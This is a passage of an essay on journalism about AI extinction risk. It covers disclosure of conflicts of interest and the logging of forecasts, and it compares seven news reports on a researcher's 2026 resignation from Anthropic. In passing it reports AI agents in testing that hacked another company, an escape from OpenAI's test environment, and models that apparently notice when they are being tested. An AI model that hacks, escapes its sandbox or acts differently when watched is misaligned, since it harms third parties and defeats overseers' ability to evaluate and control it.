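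Many publishers also sell AI companies the right to use their articles. OpenAI's deal with Hearst covers 40 local newspapers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Axios has a deal too. Its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, told CJR, "If that payment feels like it's a fair transaction price, you say yes." Axios has since published the report on staff who think OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models are unsafe, so such a deal evidently doesn't prevent unwelcome coverage.

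Other publishers have the opposite interest. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023. In June 2026 its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, told an industry congress that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" about abuses by AI companies (Reuters Institute, *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news*). A newspaper suing an AI company might benefit if the public saw that company as reckless. It is less clear how a lawsuit or a licence would affect coverage of extinction, since a publisher could attack an AI company by calling its product either dangerous or overrated.

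Each interest calls for a sentence in the article, near the first mention of the company or funder concerned. The wording could be as plain as this:

| Interest | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Fellowship | "The Tarbell Center pays this reporter's salary. Its largest donor also funds groups that warn about AI risk." |
| Donor who appears in the story | "The institute gives money to the program that pays this reporter." |
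| Licensing deal | "OpenAI pays this newspaper to use its articles." |
| Lawsuit | "This newspaper is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles." |

Some conflicts of interest require more than disclosure. Transformer bars reporters from covering an AI company that employs their spouse, and its staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover. But its disclosure policy excludes friendships. Researchers, funders and reporters in this field may go to the same parties, and a close friendship can matter more than a small grant, so at least the editor should know about it.

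### Going back to old forecasts

SPJ asked journalists to "gather, update and correct information throughout the life of a news story." For a ten-year forecast, that means following up for a decade, but most newsrooms will have forgotten the forecast within a month. It takes little effort for a reporter to log each forecast's date, the speaker's exact words, the predicted event, the deadline and any conditions, and to set a reminder to check it again.

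The final outcome will often reveal very little. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally. One gives extinction within ten years a 10 percent chance, and the other gives it 0.01 percent. If people are still here after ten years, the probability that the first forecaster had the better estimate becomes:

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.9999) ≈ 0.47

The probability that the first forecaster is right started at 0.50, so a decade of survival has hardly changed it. If the forecaster had said 95 percent, it would have dropped to about 0.05. Survival is a good test of forecasts that doom is nearly certain, but a very poor test of 10 percent forecasts. A columnist who in 2036 mocks people who said 10 percent for being wrong will have misunderstood their forecast.

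The log is therefore much more useful if the reporter also asks for predictions that could be proved wrong sooner. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, could say what he expects AI systems to do by 2028 if he is right. LeCun, who expects gradual progress, could say how large a jump in a single year would change his mind. Neither answer would settle the question of extinction, but after a few years readers would know whose view of AI had been more accurate.

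The newsroom should also record its own claims, including headlines, in the log. When one is wrong, the correction should appear where the original readers will see it. Transformer dates its corrections and repeats significant ones in a later edition of its newsletter, which is a good model for any outlet that sent the original prediction to people's phones.

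## A worked case: the September 2026 resignation story

The coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a good test of this advice because many newsrooms wrote about the same few posts at the same time. Most early reports quoted Coxon accurately under sober headlines. But reporters made some serious factual errors, and some critics of the coverage made more. None of the seven reports compared below quotes a researcher who thinks the risk is low.

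### The posts and the replies

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from a vast amount of text. On 8 September 2026 he gave the *Wall Street Journal* an interview and announced his resignation in an X thread, which Queally (2026) reprinted almost word for word. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it may cause everyone's death "by the end of the decade."

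The rest of the thread was less bleak. Coxon was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down together, though he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Evan Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the post about what AI's builders believe, according to the timestamps on the copies in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He quoted that post, wrote that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He didn't endorse the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. He thought the company was trying its best, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence."

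Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, joined in, writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes," possibly within a few years. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He didn't know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Zeteo still counted him among nine experts warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon."

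Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and that "most people could die," Axios reported.

These people were not all agreeing with the same claim. Coxon described a belief about the end of the decade, while Hubinger gave a figure for ten years, which could be right even if there were almost no risk before 2031. Marks included outcomes other than extinction. Christiano made a conditional claim with no deadline, and wrote about most people rather than everyone.

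Neither company said much at first. Anthropic replied to CNN by pointing to Hubinger's second post, in which he called the risk from present models low.

### What Coxon knew and what he predicted

Coxon's statements differ a good deal in how far anyone could check them.

| Coxon's statement | Kind of claim | Support by 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone this decade | What colleagues believe | Several colleagues publicly agreed on the danger, though not on the date |
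| Executives sound calmer in the press than in private | What he heard | No names, dates or messages |
| AI will soon be able to "hack anything" | Prediction | The summer's break-ins show some of this ability, but nothing close to "anything" |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgment | Depends on how much risk a company may take |

The first claim is the strongest if "the people building AI" means many of them. Nobody has shown that it holds for most of them. Staff who agreed with Coxon had a reason to reply to him, while colleagues who thought he was exaggerating could ignore the thread. Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried, which a reporter could have tried to check with a few dozen phone calls.

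Even if every employee shared the belief, it could be mistaken. Their agreement would be important news about the companies, but only indirect evidence about the risk.

A day after making the judgment in the last row, Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop*, an interview from Wednesday, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. This is consistent with the thread if he considers it irresponsible to take part in the race at all, however carefully. But most people who read that a company isn't "acting responsibly" will assume it has already done something specific, so a report needs both statements.

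### Seven reports compared

All seven reports appeared on 9 September:

- Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote the Associated Press (AP) story.
- Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) consists largely of quotes from Coxon, Hubinger and Marks.
- Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives*, covered it for *Fortune*.
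- The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) puts the resignation in the context of American politics.
- Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, wrote CNN's report.
- PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) is a television interview with Amrith Ramkumar, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had spoken to Coxon.
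- Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, wrote for HotHardware, a technology site.

The table scores each on seven questions. Did it state the claims exactly? Did it attribute each time limit to the right person? Did it describe Coxon's job and interests? Did it include anyone independent of the AI companies who could assess the claim? Did it include any argument against the warning? Did it offer evidence beyond opinion? Was the headline accurate? "Partly" means that something was only partly correct or partly included.

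| Report | Claim | Time limit | Job and interests | Independent voices | Dissent | Evidence | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huamani, AP | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Axios | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Nolan, *Fortune* | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
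| Gold and colleagues, CNN | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| PBS News Hour | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Leong, HotHardware | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because the questions aren't equally important. A reversed probability, for example, does more damage than a missing quote.

Five of the seven headlines are accurate, and most of those use Coxon's own words. Most of the reports also mention the summer's hacking incidents, so readers got some evidence along with the opinions.

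The reports are weakest on independent voices and dissent. Six of them contain some argument against the warning or the people giving it. Axios, for instance, mentions unnamed critics who think the companies are hyping their products, and Ramkumar describes a similar charge by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president on AI. But a charge about motives doesn't explain why a researcher might think extinction unlikely. The Inquirer quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, celebrating a new model, but his remark doesn't address the danger.

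Nolan came closest to providing an independent view. She cited AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers and pointed out that the typical answer to one question, 10 percent, was close to Hubinger's figure. The comparison makes Hubinger look more typical than he is, because the survey question had no deadline and also covered outcomes short of extinction. Still, none of the other six reports included a survey figure.

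Reporters had only a few hours, which excuses part of this, but they could have phoned a sceptic. Some sceptics were already writing. The computer scientist Cal Newport published a reply the same day, titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and carries out the answer. He doubts that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven. He also thinks that agents with hacking tools and no supervision are dangerous, and that companies should stop making them more powerful. The reports lacked this sort of view, though it doesn't fully answer Hubinger, who was worried about future systems that AI itself would help to design.

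### Errors in the coverage

CNN made the worst error. Gold and colleagues wrote that Hubinger put the chance at "under 10%" over the next decade, when he had written ">10%." Perhaps someone misread the symbol. A reader couldn't have spotted the mistake, since "under 10%" sounds like something a cautious scientist would say.

On PBS, host Geoff Bennett attributed a "roughly 10 percent" chance to Coxon, who had given no number in his thread. Ramkumar had correctly credited the figure to a scientist at Anthropic a few minutes earlier.

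Several outlets confused "the end of the decade" with "within a decade," a difference of about six years. Leong's headline has Coxon warning about 2036. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) puts the wrong deadline in quotation marks in its headline, although its text quotes Coxon correctly. Axios made the opposite mistake, summarising all three researchers as warning about "this decade."

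Leong also called Coxon a safety researcher, which suggests that Coxon had inside knowledge of failing safety work. His job was to help make the models, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) correctly placed him on the pretraining team. According to a caption in Leong's article, Anthropic "chooses to suppress" the risk. The charge is odd because two of the company's team leaders were discussing the risk in public that day, and one was citing its published risk report.

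Some coverage overstated Coxon's time at Anthropic. He had written that he spent three years in total at the two companies, and he told Axios that only four months of that were at Anthropic. AP's wording, "three years doing research at both," could mean three years in total or three years at each. *Fortune* republished a later version of the AP story, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), with a new headline about what Coxon saw "in 3 years of working at the lab."

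Accounts also differ on which day the posts appeared, but that matters much less. Nolan dated the thread to Monday, which is wrong in every time zone. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, says Hubinger replied the following day, while others say he replied the same night. Zeteo's copies show both posts in the early hours of 9 September. If those times are Greenwich time, as seems likely, Coxon posted just after 8 p.m. on Tuesday in New York, when it was already Wednesday in London.

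Some errors weakened what people had said. AP reported that "some" developers think AI could "threaten human life," which is milder than saying that AI's builders think it could kill everyone. Other errors made claims stronger. Nolan quoted Marks on extinction but left out "or similarly bad outcomes." She also wrote that OpenAI's staff had not internalised the stakes, when Coxon had said this of "many" of them.

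CBS News' *Anthropic researcher raises alarm after quitting job*, a video report, put "could kill us all" in its headline without mentioning that Coxon was describing other people's belief. According to the summary, he alleged that both companies know they are gambling with people's lives. In fact, he thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. Similarly, as the first section noted, Chivers' Semafor piece introduced Christiano's warning about loss of control with a headline about extinction.

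NDTV printed Hubinger's first post under the heading "Anthropic's Response," although he had written "I personally think." Anthropic did later adopt his second post as its reply to CNN, which made it harder to separate his views from the company's, but his personal estimate of extinction risk was still not Anthropic's.

AP wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can view a post many times. Zeteo's copy of the post about what AI's builders believe shows 24.1 million views, and Hubinger's reply shows 40.2 million, so the much larger totals in the news must refer to the opening post or the whole thread.

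### Judging the critics

Bode made the most serious accusation, that the press had spent weeks telling the public that software "had gained human-level awareness" and was about to kill everybody. Nobody in the seven reports makes either claim. Axios told readers that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. Bennett explained on PBS that the fear was of a chain of events involving far more capable systems, not of a chatbot out to kill everyone.

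Bode may have had other coverage in mind, but his example, from the *New York Times*, is about presenting Coxon as a brave rebel. The closest thing to a claim that models are aware is in the later Axios interview, where Coxon said that they "know when they're being tested" and think about it. Axios could have described the behavior that shows this, but quoting Coxon's remark is still far from reporting that models are sentient.

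Bode also wrote that Coxon's main concern was software that is already sentient, when Coxon was worried about future systems. Bode's essay therefore does worse on exact claims than any of the reports in the table.

Some of his other complaints are justified. Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, and he produced no documents. Axios called him a "whistleblower" in the headline of an interview in which he said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety. Forlini quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who objected that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he had revealed no private information about what they did. Krietzberg is right, and "former researcher" would have been a better description.

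Both sides were careless about Coxon's money. Bode said Coxon had made "a small fortune" but gave no source. Ramkumar said Coxon no longer had "skin in the game," and Forlini thought giving up Anthropic shares protected Coxon from the charge of profiting. Coxon left two months before those shares would have vested, but he told Axios he still had equity in OpenAI, which was preparing to go public. His warning could raise or lower the value of that stake.

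Bode emphasizes a Fox News appearance in which Coxon praised Donald Trump's dealmaking and agreed that global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed. Readers may reasonably trust Coxon's forecasts less because of it. But it has no bearing on whether his colleagues are afraid, because several of them have said that they are.

*For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026, *Irish Times*) argues that apocalyptic ideas feed AI hype and help the industry attract investment. They could do that even if everyone involved is sincere, so Coxon's resignation doesn't refute this claim. A week-by-week record of investment before and after such warnings would be a better test.

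His colleague Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers." The comparison mostly supports him, although nobody could have told readers whether the belief is correct. Reporters established that senior people at Anthropic hold it. With more work, they could also have found out how common it is, what the companies had done wrong and why other researchers disagree.

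Newport's essay fails the headline test as badly as anything in the press. Anthropic's staff gave a warning, and his phrase "threatened to kill billions of people" turns it into a threat. He also says they declared no interest in stopping, but no such declaration appears in the posts he quotes.

### Why this warning spread

Several better-known researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings but got far less attention. In the *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the posts' view counts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in its first two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

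Ramkumar's explanation on PBS was that Coxon was quitting the industry. That can't be the main reason, because Sharma also left the industry to concentrate on writing and poetry, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on the current employees who backed Coxon. Hubinger's reply had more views than the post it quoted, which fits this. He also points to public anger about data centres. By September at least 71 percent of Americans opposed having one built nearby, so people were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. That anger probably helped, but opinion had already turned against data centres in February and March, about when Sharma resigned to little effect.

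The biggest change between Sharma's warning and Coxon's was the summer's hacking. Forlini and Ramkumar both mention it as a reason, because it gave people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Lichtenberg's account is less convincing because he mentions the escape from OpenAI's test environment only as background to the July letter from AI staff.

He also describes an "availability cascade," a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they hear it repeated, then repeat it themselves, which makes it seem more plausible to others. Both true and false claims can spread this way, and a small accident of timing can start the process. A cascade explains how a popular post can become inescapable, but not why this one did. There was only one event, so nobody can separate the effects of the hacking, the employees'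 support and luck.

For reporters, this means that a view count is no evidence that a warning is true. Lichtenberg makes this point himself, after opening his article with the remark that "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly." Crowds are wise when their members judge independently, which people in a cascade don't do.

### A model report

A reporter could have written this on the evening of 10 September:

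> *AI's builders fear it could kill everyone, says researcher who quit Anthropic*
>
> Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday, says people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast rivals, but fears it will. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that he and colleagues believe AI could kill everyone. He said the company has no plan yet for making superintelligent AI do what people intend. His personal estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years is above 10 percent, but he considers today's models low-risk. Cal Newport, a computer scientist outside the industry, doubts that current kinds of AI agent can become superintelligent on their own, though he expects them to do harm. In a 2023 survey that 15 percent of invited AI researchers answered, the median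 estimate was a 5 percent chance of extinction, or similarly permanent loss of power, within 100 years. This summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, Hugging Face. Coxon trained models at Anthropic for four months and left before his shares vested. He still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Anthropic referred CNN to Hubinger's comment on today's models.

Hubinger's remark about the missing plan takes priority over his percentage because his job puts him in a position to know whether a plan exists. Stanciuc saw this at once and described the remark as "the person responsible for the work describing its state." An editor could reasonably put the remark in the headline instead of Coxon's warning.

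Newport is included because he gives a reason for his doubts and doesn't work for an AI company. He speaks only for himself, so the survey is needed to show where most researchers stood. The survey is three years old, so the sentence gives its year. The break-in has its own paragraph, without interpretation, to keep it separate from the forecasts.

The report omits the view count and the word "whistleblower," as well as Hinton and Christiano. Omitting Christiano is the hardest choice to defend, because he is well qualified and his fear of losing control of AI differs from Coxon's claim. He would be the first addition if the report had another 50 words.

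Queally wrote that Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill the week before to ban superintelligence, while AP later reported that Sanders said he would introduce one soon. A reporter should check the congressional record before printing either version.
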